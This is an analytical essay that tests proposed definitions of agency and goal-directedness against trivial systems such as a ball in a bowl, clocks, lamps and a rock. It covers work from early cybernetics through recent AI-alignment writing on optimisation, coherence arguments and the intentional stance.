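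In more recent versions, the claim is only that free energy falls on average. Aguilera and colleagues reply with a two-variable system that spirals towards a resting point while its average flow is directed away from that point. They compare the claim to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which tells us little about what an individual organism with its own history will do.

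### From states to paths

In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel replies that these derivations are largely correct but do not refute the principle. He accepts that the version based on probabilities of states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on probabilities of whole paths would do better.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) develops such a version. It doesn't assume that the system has reached a steady state, and its blanket condition follows from the table of influences as long as the random disturbances are independent. The radiator example shows the improvement, since the two thermometers are independent given the radiator's entire temperature history, which contains everything they have in common.

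However, the clocks no longer fit Kirchhoff and colleagues' description. Both pendulums push on the beam, so its motion depends on an internal and an external state at once, which the table does not allow. If we know how the beam moved and how hard the first clock pushed, we can work out how hard the second pushed. We can repair this by dividing the first clock, so that its escapement (the toothed mechanism that keeps the pendulum going) is the internal state and its pendulum is the active state. The beam is then the sensory state, and the whole second clock is the external state. The table allows all the influences in this arrangement, so the first clock has a blanket again, but only because we chose to draw it in a different place.

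### Inert, active and strange particles

Friston and colleagues call anything with a suitable blanket a *particle*, provided that its most likely internal paths encode a distribution over external paths. They then sort particles into kinds:

- An *inert* particle has no active states, and an *active* particle has some.
- A *conservative* particle is an active one whose own states undergo almost no random fluctuation. Arguably, all large objects qualify.
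- A *strange* particle is a conservative one whose active states don't directly influence its internal states. It can detect its own actions only through their effects on its senses, so its internal states encode beliefs about those actions too.

They attribute apparent agency only to strange particles. In their example, a fish appears to be searching for food, but it "believes" that the water is carrying it towards food, and its movements make the belief come true. They also deny that the theory implies that minds are everywhere, because its claims about minds can apply only to active particles. Nobody outside an inert particle can check whether its interior, such as the inside of a black hole in their example, infers anything.

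A stone's outer skin exchanges heat with the air, a deeper layer with the skin, and the core with that layer. If the skin is sensory, the deeper layer active and the core internal, the stone is an active particle, and a conservative one because it is large. It is an example of Biehl and colleagues' chain. According to Friston and colleagues, conservative particles look as if they purposefully seek preferred sensations and information, so the stone would too. If the modeller ignores the heat the stone gives off and includes only the heat it absorbs, the stone has no active states and counts as inert.

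The strange category is the first condition in this theory to exclude both the stone and the pendulum clock, because the stone's deeper layer warms the core directly and the pendulum acts directly on the escapement.

Other trivial systems still qualify as strange particles. One example involves a ring of four lamps, each of which gradually adjusts to 90% of the brightness of its left-hand neighbour. Lamp 1 is external, lamp 2 sensory, lamp 3 internal and lamp 4 active, and only lamp 1 flickers at random. Lamp 4 affects lamp 3 only through lamps 1 and 2, as the definition requires, and each history of lamp 2 produces a different history in lamp 3. Lamps 2, 3 and 4 together are therefore a strange particle. By the theory's definitions, lamp 3 encodes beliefs about lamp 4's brightness, although the ring steers nothing.

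Friston and colleagues could reply that the lamps are at the bottom of a scale, with people much further up. They claim only that such systems look as if they infer, and they accept that sentient behaviour, in their sense, can be so elementary that it is trivial. Their example is a thermostat, which shows only a weak form of sentient behaviour because it has a single degree of freedom. They also leave open how far into the future a particle's model extends, so some particles merely react while others plan. They suggest that researchers could place a particle on this scale by fitting models of its dynamics to recorded data. Such data might show that the ring has the right pattern of influences, but the lamps already satisfy that part of the definition. Excluding them would require a threshold on the scale, and the definition of a strange particle doesn't contain one.

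## Do tests based on behaviour exclude a ball in a bowl?

A ball in a bowl rolls back and forth until friction stops it at the bottom, wherever it started. If someone pushes it, it comes back. Nobody would call the ball an agent, but many theorists have taken this pattern of behaviour as the mark of a goal. Their tests depend only on where a system ends up and whether it still gets there after a disturbance, so they don't require beliefs, Markov blankets or internal models.

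### Purpose in early cybernetics

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed a test of this kind in a paper that helped to found cybernetics. They study an object through its inputs and outputs and ignore its internal structure. Behaviour, for them, is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and they classify it in steps:

- Behaviour is *active* if the object itself is the source of the energy, and otherwise *passive*, like the flight of a thrown stone.
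- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if negative feedback controls it, which means that the object's remaining distance from the goal corrects its movement along the way.

A target-seeking torpedo passes every step. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too fast for signals from the frog to correct it.

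Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that a clock is purposeful. They accept that its designer had a purpose and that its movement is orderly, but say it doesn't strive towards any specific final condition. Only the word "final" in their definition supports this verdict. The definition also requires a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event, and the Aberystwyth clock has such a correlation in time with the Brighton clock. A clock that nobody winds does reach a final condition, because it stops.

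Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purposeful behaviour is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because of voluntary action. When we decide to drink from a glass, we choose the purpose and the muscles follow automatically. A movement can be purposeful even if it fails to reach its goal. In some patients with damage to the cerebellum, the purpose is clear, but the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to a light-seeking machine that overshoots further with each correction.

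The ball in the bowl fails the 1943 test only because of its rule about energy. The ball's energy comes from whoever pushed or lifted it, so its behaviour is passive and can't be purposeful. This rule excludes too much. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy stays outside the bird, yet a soaring vulture may be looking for food. The rule also excludes some controllers. The ancient Greek inventor Ktesibios kept the water level constant in the vessel that fed his water clock, using a method that *The Things We Do* compares to a modern flush toilet. In a toilet cistern, the rising water lifts a float that closes the valve, and the water supplies all the energy.

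The rule also admits trivial systems. A wind-up toy mouse in a bowl moves by its own spring and, if its wheels turn freely, ends up at the bottom when the spring runs down.

### Taylor's criticism and the compass needle

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried a criticism of the scheme, a reply and a rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) observes that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a perfectly static object "exhibits behavior" when other things move around it. Taylor also points out that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, as the hands of a clock do.

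Taylor also restates negative feedback, saying that it controls an object when the effects of the object's behaviour act back on the object indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing. The ball fits this description, since rolling right takes it onto a slope that pushes it left.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor's objections, Rosenblueth and Wiener revised their scheme to allow passive behaviour to be purposeful, and gave a compass and a weighted roulette as examples. In 1943, a roulette had been their example of a device designed to have no purpose. The revision lets the soaring bird and the float valve count as purposeful, but it also removes the only rule that excluded the ball. After a push, a compass needle swings back and settles on north, much as the ball settles at the bottom of the bowl.

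In the rejoinder, Taylor said again that it is hard to identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly assuming a human purpose. If any state that results can count as the goal, every process has a goal. He also conceded that he had not given his own view of purpose, and offered an account based on belief and desire. His notion of belief is broad enough that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

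Taylor added that the cyberneticians' thesis was more than thirty years old, and that a 1917 paper had reviewed it using the familiar examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. That paper, Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, starts from the idea that an action is purposeful when it occurs because it agrees with the agent's expectation.

The ball fails any test that requires beliefs or expectations, provided we can tell which things have them, which is hard to do from behaviour alone. For instance, an observer using Virgo and colleagues' method can consistently attribute a belief to a doorstop.

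### Why the ball shows persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, described two marks of goal-directed behaviour. *Plasticity* means that a system can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. *Persistence* means that the system changes in ways that compensate for disturbances, so that it still reaches that end. A cat chasing a mouse around the furniture shows both.

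So does the ball, as a little mechanics shows. Let x be its distance from the lowest point of a shallow bowl and v its velocity. Then

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −kx − cv,

where k depends on the steepness of the bowl and c on the friction. Define the energy (per unit of mass) as

E = ½v² + ½kx².

Its rate of change is

dE/dt = v(−kx − cv) + kxv = −cv².

The energy therefore falls whenever the ball is moving. The ball can't stay still anywhere except the lowest point, because everywhere else the slope accelerates it. So it must end at x = 0 with v = 0 wherever it starts, which is plasticity. A push gives it a new position and velocity, but by the same argument it still returns to rest at x = 0, which is persistence. With k = 9 and c = 1, and time in seconds, a ball displaced by 5 cm swings less than half a millimetre from the lowest point after ten seconds.

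A pendulum making small swings follows the same equations, with c representing friction at the pivot and air resistance. If c were zero, the energy would stay constant and neither the ball nor the pendulum would ever settle. If c were negative, the swings would grow, as they do in the overshooting machine.

The same equations can describe a real controller. Suppose we put a motorised ball on a flat table, measure its position x and velocity v, and program the motor to accelerate it by −kx − cv. Engineers call this proportional-derivative control. The motorised ball and the ball in the bowl move identically after every push, so no test based only on their paths can classify one as an agent but not the other. To tell them apart, we would have to look at what produces the force or try a different intervention, such as unplugging the sensor.

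### Directive correlation and independent variables

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) examines how a response fits its circumstances. When an anti-aircraft gun follows an aircraft, the aircraft's earlier course, c, affects both its later position, E(c), and the gun's aim, R(c). Sommerhoff calls the aim *directively correlated* with the position if, for every course in some range, R(c) would produce a hit when paired with E(c), but the aim for a different course would not. A single lucky shot isn't enough, because the definition also covers courses the aircraft didn't take.

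The ball can meet this definition too. Let c be the direction of the push, E the side of the bowl the ball is on, and R the direction in which the slope drives it. After a push to the right, the ball is on the right and the slope drives it left. After a push to the left, both are reversed. In both cases the force returns the ball to the bottom, whereas a ball on the right with a force to the right would leave the bowl. The slope's force is therefore directively correlated with the ball's position, unless we restrict which variables can count as E and R.

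Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) requires the variables that control the outcome to be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A pendulum fails this requirement because its angle determines the force with which gravity pulls the bob back along its arc. For a 1 kg bob hanging 5° from the vertical, that force can only be about 0.85 newtons.

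Body temperature seems to pass the test. Shivering, blood flow through the skin and sweating all help control it. In principle, any amount of shivering is compatible with any blood flow through the skin. In the cold, the body shivers more and sends less blood to the skin, but the nervous system coordinates these changes, and no law of mechanics requires them to occur together.

However, these variables aren't independent in a working body. A healthy person's temperature largely determines how much they sweat, so if we include the nervous system's connections, the body fails in the same way as the pendulum. The fact that an injury could break those connections is a weak reason to leave them out, because the force on the pendulum at a given angle can also change. On the Moon, the force on the same bob at the same angle would be only 0.14 newtons. The result also depends on which variables we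 choose. A pendulum's position and velocity are independent, since it can pass a given point at many different speeds.

A defender could answer that the body has a separate mechanism that links its variables and that we could disconnect, whereas gravity isn't a removable part of the pendulum. This requirement excludes the pendulum, but it admits a door that a spring pulls shut, even though the spring is no more an agent than gravity is. If we unhook the spring, the door's angle no longer determines the force on the door.

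We could instead ask how the link arose. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) argues that natural selection accounts for the end-directed structures and processes of living things. A test based on natural selection would distinguish the body from the ball, but it would depend on history as well as behaviour. We would also need a different explanation for thermostats.

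### Basins and targets

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) revives the approach for a different purpose, to describe what computer programs that solve optimisation problems have in common with people who build a house. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any configuration in a broad *basin of attraction* to a smaller *target set*, and continues to do so despite disturbances on the way. The definition applies to a whole closed system, which includes both what does the optimising and what it works on.

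Flint imagines builders in a sealed chamber with their materials, food and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. A program that calculates the square root of two recovers in a similar way. It repeatedly adjusts an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)², so if we overwrite a good estimate with 1, the estimate returns to about 1.414.

The program's basin is smaller than Flint takes it to be; he includes every number the computer can represent. With the step size in his code, a starting estimate of −1 converges to −1.414, and one of 100 jumps to about −3,900 and then moves further away at every step.

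The ball in a valley is one of Flint's own examples of an optimizing system. The valley is the basin, and the bottom is the target. The ball rolls back to the bottom after a change to its position or velocity, but it wouldn't if someone turned it into a cube. A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

Similarly, the two unconnected clocks fail the definition because they never realign after someone moves a hand. Choosing a different target set can't fix this, because their joint dynamics are injective. Any 24 joint states lead to 24 different joint states an hour later, so they can never all end up in a target set of 12. By contrast, the tracker that pursues a target around a ring merges states, since (6, 6) and (6, 7) both lead to (7, 7).

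The rock on the beach also fails. Its joint dynamics are injective in the version with even and odd hours, and if someone carries it to the seabed, it stays there. A test that requires recovery after a push therefore excludes the clocks and the rock but admits the ball. It also admits the pendulum clocks on a shared beam if the target is the gap between them.

The ball passes only if we record its position and ignore the heat it produces. As far as physicists know, the detailed dynamics of a closed physical system are also injective. Two balls that start at different heights both stop at the bottom, but they heat their bowls and the surrounding air by slightly different amounts, so the final states are not exactly the same. This is also true of the builders and their house, so it isn't a special objection to the ball. But it means that whether a system converges on a small target depends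 on the choice of coarse-graining, which Flint's definition doesn't specify.

This leaves an observer a lot of freedom. Billiard balls are another of Flint's non-examples, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. But if the target is that all the balls are at rest, they reach it from almost any start. *Defining optimization*, a page from Dovetail's wiki, describes a more extreme trick, which is to claim that a system was optimising for exactly what it ended up doing. Flint's definition at least rules this out, because it requires other starting points to lead to the same target.

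### Bottle caps

Another type of definition compares the world with and without the system. Under one such definition, a system optimises for a goal if and only if the goal has a higher value than it would if the system didn't exist or its parts were randomly scrambled. Filan gives a counterexample in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and without it the water could go almost anywhere, so by this definition the cap optimises for water in the bottle. Filan is concerned that people may write code that contains an optimiser without realising it. For example, they might train a neural network to score well on a task and end up with one that itself searches for good actions. A definition that can't distinguish such a network from a bottle cap wouldn't help them find it.

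Flint's requirement of recovery handles the cap better. If some water spills out and we put the cap back on, the water doesn't return to the bottle. The ball does return to the bottom of the bowl after a push, so the cap and the ball need different replies.

Filan later noticed that the comparison can also miss real optimisers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use to argue that a person can be responsible for an act without having been able to do otherwise. For example, if a thermostat has a backup that would keep the room at exactly the same temperature, removing the thermostat makes no difference to the temperature. By the definition, the thermostat therefore doesn't optimise for that temperature, even though it is the only device controlling it.

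In a later review of the bottle-cap essay, Filan describes agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". The ball in the bowl and the motorised ball support this view, because they follow the same paths and differ only in their workings. But a test for agency is supposed to identify which workings make something an agent, and this view doesn't specify them.

### A black hole and the premise about distant effects

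The premise of Wentworth's agent-like structure problem is stricter than Flint's definition because it requires the system to steer far-away parts of the world into few states. The bowl doesn't qualify, because it acts only on a ball that touches it. A black hole, which a reader proposed in reply to Wentworth, is a more serious candidate because it acts at a distance.

Still, a black hole draws in only some of the matter around it. If a black hole with the Sun's mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would stay in its orbit, and a small nudge would only move the Earth to a slightly different orbit. Flint's satellite behaves in the same way. The black hole's basin contains only matter that heads almost straight for it or loses speed on the way, for example through friction in a surrounding disc of gas.

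It is also unclear whether the matter ends up in a small portion of its possible states. It does in terms of position, because it all falls into a small region. But physicists also assign a black hole an entropy, which measures how many detailed states are compatible with what an outsider can observe. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has more than a billion billion times the Sun's entropy, so by this measure the matter has far more possible states after it falls in than before.

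A defender of the conjecture might therefore count detailed states to exclude the black hole. But this also excludes the builders, because they eat food and give off heat, and the entropy of their sealed chamber rises as they build the house. To exclude only the black hole, the defender must group states so that "a house matching the blueprint" is a small target and "inside the black hole" is a large one. There may be a principled way to do this. But if the defender chooses the grouping because builders plan and black holes don't, the defender is assuming the link between behaviour and structure that the conjecture was supposed to establish.

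### Does it help to say that the ball is a weak case?

Flint accepts that the ball optimises, but says that optimisation comes in degrees. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley lets the system recover from more kinds of disturbance. For example, the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. Flint describes a sequence of systems that optimise increasingly strongly, from the ball alone to the ball with a capable robot. *Defining optimization* also accepts that simple systems with attractors are optimisers, but reserves the word "agents" for a more interesting class.

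This is a good defence of the definition because Flint doesn't present it as a test for agency. A tree fits the definition of an optimizing system, but Flint doesn't count it as a goal-directed agent. The ball is a counterexample only if someone uses the definition to identify agents.

To find agents with the scale, we need a way to rank systems on it. The ranking is easy in Flint's example because the valley remains when we add the robot, so gravity still brings the ball down if the robot breaks. It is harder if the robot returns the ball to a painted mark on a flat floor.

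| Disturbance | Ball in a bowl | Ball and robot on a flat floor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pushes the ball | The ball returns | The robot brings it back |
| A barrier blocks the way | The ball stops at the barrier | The robot lifts it over |
| Someone swaps the ball for a cube | The cube may stick on the slope | The robot brings it back |
| The power fails | The ball returns | The ball stays where it is |

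Each system recovers from a disturbance that the other does not. We can rank the robot higher only by giving more weight to barriers and cubes than to power failures. That may be reasonable, since the robot copes with a greater variety of problems, but the test's result then depends heavily on the weights.

Flint proposes another measure, *retargetability*, which separates the two more clearly. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot take the ball somewhere else, whereas no microscopic change to the ball in the valley will make it settle in a different place. But a very simple device can also be retargetable. A marble run could have a flap, set by one bit of computer memory, that sends every marble into either the left or the right cup. Changing that bit changes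 where the marbles end up, although they still move almost entirely under gravity. The marble run has only two possible targets, while the robot could have a different one for every spot on the floor.

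## Can any object be described as pursuing a goal?

A ball in a bowl ends up in the same place from many starting points. Some tests require less than this, and count a system as an agent if we can describe its behaviour as the best way to satisfy some desire. Even a rock that never moves passes these tests.

### A utility function for a rock

Suppose in each of ten minutes the rock could stay put, roll left or roll right. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories. We assign a utility of 1 to the history in which the rock stays put throughout, and 0 to all the others. A rock that stays put then obtains the highest possible utility, and no other history would give it as much. The same method works for any other history, such as one in which the rock rolls left in the third minute.

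Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (a later title has "entail" instead of "imply"), gives a general version. A policy is a rule that gives an action a for every possible history h. For any policy, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so every policy maximises some utility function.

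Scoring each step separately can fail if the system's actions affect how many steps there are. A rock in the path of a bulldozer would lose a point by rolling aside, but it would then survive and gain many more by staying put. The all-or-nothing utility function avoids this problem because a single move reduces the total to 0.

Shah argues that coherence arguments, which concern the losses caused by inconsistent preferences, don't establish that an AI much smarter than us would pursue goals, which would be dangerous if the goals were even slightly wrong. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three pennies less. According to these arguments, anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility follows a dominated strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and in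 at least one situation is certain to do better. This suggests that an AI much smarter than us would look like a maximiser of expected utility. Shah replies that it wouldn't necessarily pursue goals, because the same description also fits systems that pursue nothing. He treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed AI as a separate argument.

The best-known theorem behind coherence arguments doesn't exclude the rock. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. If there are no gambles, as Shah explains, the axioms require only a transitive ranking, and we can always rank what actually happened above every other possible history. Even the drinker satisfies the axioms if we suppose that she enjoys swapping drinks.

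### Restricting the desires

An obvious repair is to let utility depend only on the present state of the world, not on its history. This excludes some systems, such as the Aberystwyth clock. Suppose the clock could either advance or stop each hour, and its utility depended only on the hour it shows. Once it reached the hour with the highest utility, stopping there permanently would be at least as good as going on, so no such utility function makes running the only best behaviour. But the rock still passes the test, because we can assign the highest utility to its present position. A night watchman who patrols a building fails unless the state includes more than his position.

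Another reply is that training supplies the missing restriction. Developers and natural selection reward outcomes, so a system that wastes resources by going in circles tends to lose out to one that doesn't. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to have preferences about outcomes, but it depends on how those systems arose. The fact that some utility function fits their behaviour adds no further support.

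Grace (2021) objects that coherence need only make goal-directed behaviour more probable, not logically imply it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but allows that coherence and goal-directedness may increase together. That may be true of the AI systems people are likely to build, but the test still fails because the rock is already perfectly coherent.

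Ronny Fernandez's reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts Shah's argument as "technically sound" but adds that if a system is worth modelling as a utility maximiser, it will seem goal-directed to whoever models it that way. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards each twitch. But we have to know the twitches before we can write down the function, so it doesn't help us predict them.

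### Dennett's lectern

Daniel Dennett had already given an answer of this kind in his 1981 essay "True Believers". He imagines describing the lectern in a lecture hall as a rational agent. In this description, the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

Dennett rejects the description because it gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to match. He distinguishes three ways to predict a system:

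- From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know of the system's construction.
- From the *design stance*, we assume that the system will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set.
- From the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires.

For Dennett, the intentional stance is warranted only where it predicts better than the physical and design stances. We can often predict a chess computer's move by looking for a good move, whereas tracing the currents in its circuits would be impractical. This changes the test from whether a description is possible to whether it is useful, but Dennett doesn't define a measure of usefulness.

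### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes such a measure. It leaves out the design stance and compares two types of description. A *device* description is a rule that assigns probabilities to the system's next output based on its earlier inputs and outputs. An *agent* description specifies a utility function, an environment and an error rate, and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for that utility function.

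Each type includes many descriptions, and each description has a weight. Let M_d be the weighted average of the probabilities that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and let M_g be the same average for the agent descriptions. Orseau and colleagues start with equal probabilities for "agent" and "device", so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The test used a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can react only to the type of cell in front of it and its last move. There are 6 types of cell and 4 moves, which makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules without errors. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. The table gives the results as penalties, −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so a lower number means a better prediction.

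| Behaviour of the triangle | Device penalty | Agent penalty | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would be enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

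Orseau and colleagues also classify a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall as a device, because that simple rule explains its path better than a desire to avoid walls does. The test only shows which of the two types of description fits better, and both may fit poorly. For the random triangle, a description that gives each of the four moves a probability of one quarter has a penalty of 100 ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower than either type achieved.

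These experiments compare descriptions by how well they predict, which is better than asking whether a utility function exists. The four goals were fixed in advance, so nobody could fit a new goal to each path.

### Ten extra bits for the rock

For a more general test, Orseau and colleagues consider every computable device. They assign a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to a description ℓ bits long, so each extra bit halves the weight. They suggest similar weights for utility functions, which would give contrived goals less weight because they take more bits to describe.

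Suppose that the shortest device description of the rock is "stay put", and the shortest agent description is "work out which action keeps you here, and take it". Both predict with certainty that the rock stays put. If the second is ten bits longer, and we ignore all other descriptions, then

odds for a device = 2¹⁰ × (1/1) = 1,024 to 1.

The fraction compares the probabilities that the two descriptions give to the observed behaviour. It equals 1 however long the rock is observed, so the observations never favour either description. The probability that the rock is an agent therefore stays at its prior value of 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

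This agrees with Dennett's verdict on the lectern and handles some of his other examples well. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing a falling stone as "wanting" to reach the ground requires an added explanation of why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. They say that "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are comparably simple descriptions of a thermostat. If the descriptions are equally long and predict equally well, the probability of agency is one half, which suits a borderline case.

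Their example of a clear agent is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it takes a long list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win at go" is short. But the short description predicts only that the network will choose good moves. We need extra information to predict what it will do when several moves are good or when it makes a mistake.

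### How the verdict depends on the language

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. In a language with a short word for "wants to stay here" and no short way to say "stay put", the agent description of the rock could be ten bits shorter than the device description. The odds would then be 1,024 to 1 that the rock is an agent.

Length-based weights depend on the choice of programming language, and evidence cannot correct for that choice when classifying the rock, because the two descriptions always make the same predictions. The usual defence of these weights is that the choice soon stops mattering, which is true for prediction. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so a description's length differs between two languages by at most a fixed number of bits, and enough evidence outweighs the difference. Orseau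 and colleagues rely on this when they say that prior bias quickly vanishes.

The problem also extends to more complicated systems. As Orseau and colleagues note, the computable devices include an interpreter that works out what any given agent would do. We can therefore describe AlphaGo's network as a device by combining this interpreter with the goal of winning at go, instead of giving the long list of numbers. This description is longer than the agent description only by the length of the interpreter. Conversely, Shah's construction turns any device that behaves deterministically into an agent whose goal is to do whatever the device's rule prescribes, which also adds a fixed length. For deterministic behaviour, the best device and agent descriptions can therefore never differ in length by more than a limit set by the language.

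Orseau and colleagues suggest a different prior that also penalises computing time, so that a device description is penalised for the planning its interpreter does. An agent description incurs no such penalty for its planning, and they warn that everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals. For a 20-bit goal, this divides the weight by another 2²⁰, or about a million. They offer this only as an example of a correction, and a different correction could reverse the classification of a borderline system.

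The paper concludes that agency is relative to an observer, whose background knowledge and biases enter through the prior. This position is consistent, and the paper's subtitle calls its definition "relative". A safety researcher can still use the test to compare systems if everyone agrees on a language beforehand, but can't report the result as a fact about the system alone.

### Choosing the goals and the boundary

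The list of possible goals affects the result as much as the language does. In one experiment, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. If agents can't change goals, their penalty is 92.1, against 64.5 for devices, so the test classifies the triangle as a device. If agents can occasionally switch goals, their penalty falls to 30.3 and the test classifies the triangle as an agent. The second version is more realistic, since people do change their minds, but the triangle moves the same way in both.

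Adding one goal would also reverse the result for the triangle that runs in circles. Suppose we add "keep going round this loop" as a fifth goal, with a weight of one fifth, and only one move serves it at each step. Orseau and colleagues average over all possible error rates, which gives 25 correct moves in a row a probability of 1/26. The path then has a probability of about 1 in 130 under the agent descriptions and about 1 in 66 million under the device descriptions. The odds were over 200 million to 1 for a device and become about 500,000 to 1 for an agent.

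Adding the loop after watching the triangle is cheating, and length-based weights are meant to penalise this. The device description regains its lead if specifying the loop takes more than about 21 bits, which again depends on the language.

The test also requires an observer to draw the system's boundary. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. In their grid, the experimenter can make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. If the experimenter steers it straight to the magenta balloon, the triangle counts as an agent, even though it doesn't choose its own moves. A wooden chess queen would pass a similar test, because its moves are easier to explain as attempts to win than as reactions to the neighbouring squares.

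A defender can answer that both cases do involve an agent, and that we drew the boundary around the wrong object. This is plausible, but then we can't tell from a positive result where the agent is. Later measures have the same problem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines its measure for a variable in a causal model, so someone has to choose the variables before applying it. Virgo and colleagues likewise leave the boundary to the observer when they attribute beliefs to a doorstop.

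### What McGregor and colleagues prove about trivial goals

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which goals and beliefs an observer can consistently attribute to a system, whether or not it is "really" an agent. They want a theory of this kind to cover thermostats, because even people who deny that a thermostat is an agent can ask in what sense it behaves like one. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

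One formal test for agency describes a system only by how its outputs depend on earlier inputs and outputs. The observer then imagines an environment that responds to the system and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't detect. Attributing a goal to the system is permissible if its behaviour maximises the probability that success occurs at least once in this environment. The imagined environment represents what the system "believes", so it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

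Every system has a permissible attribution, because in an environment where success never occurs, all behaviours do equally well and so all are optimal. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter condition, that the behaviour is the only optimal one, and prove that a behaviour can meet it if and only if it is deterministic.

The proof that every deterministic behaviour qualifies uses an environment in which any deviation from that behaviour sends the system into a "doom" environment, where success never occurs. For example, suppose that each correct step has a one-half chance of producing success. A system that never deviates will eventually succeed with probability 1, while one that deviates after three correct steps succeeds with a probability of only 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. Success must never be guaranteed during the run, because a system that was certain to have succeeded could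 do anything afterwards. Every input must also have some chance of occurring, because the system's response to an impossible input wouldn't matter.

Random behaviour can't be the only best way to achieve a goal, because it is a mixture of other behaviours. For example, a system that chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin has a success probability halfway between those of always choosing heads and always choosing tails, so at least one of these does at least as well as the coin.

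The rock is even easier to describe as pursuing a goal than other deterministic systems are. If we say that it has only one possible action, it has only one possible behaviour, which is uniquely optimal for any goal. We can say that the rock wants to stay put, to win at chess or to lose at chess. We learn something about the rock from such a description only if we imagine that it could have moved.

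McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say that it suggests a challenge for Orseau and colleagues' approach. The theorem refutes any test that counts a system as an agent merely because its behaviour is optimal for some goal. But Orseau and colleagues also weigh how simple each description is and how well it predicts. The theorem shows that an approach like theirs must rely entirely on restrictions or weights to exclude trivial goals, but it doesn't rule out that reasonable weights exist.

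### Can consistency or limited memory remove the trivial goals?

Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't exclude trivial attributions. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible now, a suitably updated version is permissible at the next step. The update is Bayesian but, oddly, the system must also assume it hasn't succeeded yet.

For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the system succeeds at the first step and enters environment X, and a 10% chance that it fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell the two apart. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. A second success adds nothing, so the system should choose B, as if it were certain to be in Y. This constrains how an observer may revise the attributed beliefs, but the doom attribution satisfies the constraint. After each correct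 step, success in the updated environment still requires exactly the behaviour that the system goes on to show.

McGregor and colleagues doubt that the doom attribution would often be a fruitful explanation, but they acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to distinguish better attributions from worse ones. They suspect that bounded rationality may provide one, by comparing a system only with others that have similar limits, such as limited memory.

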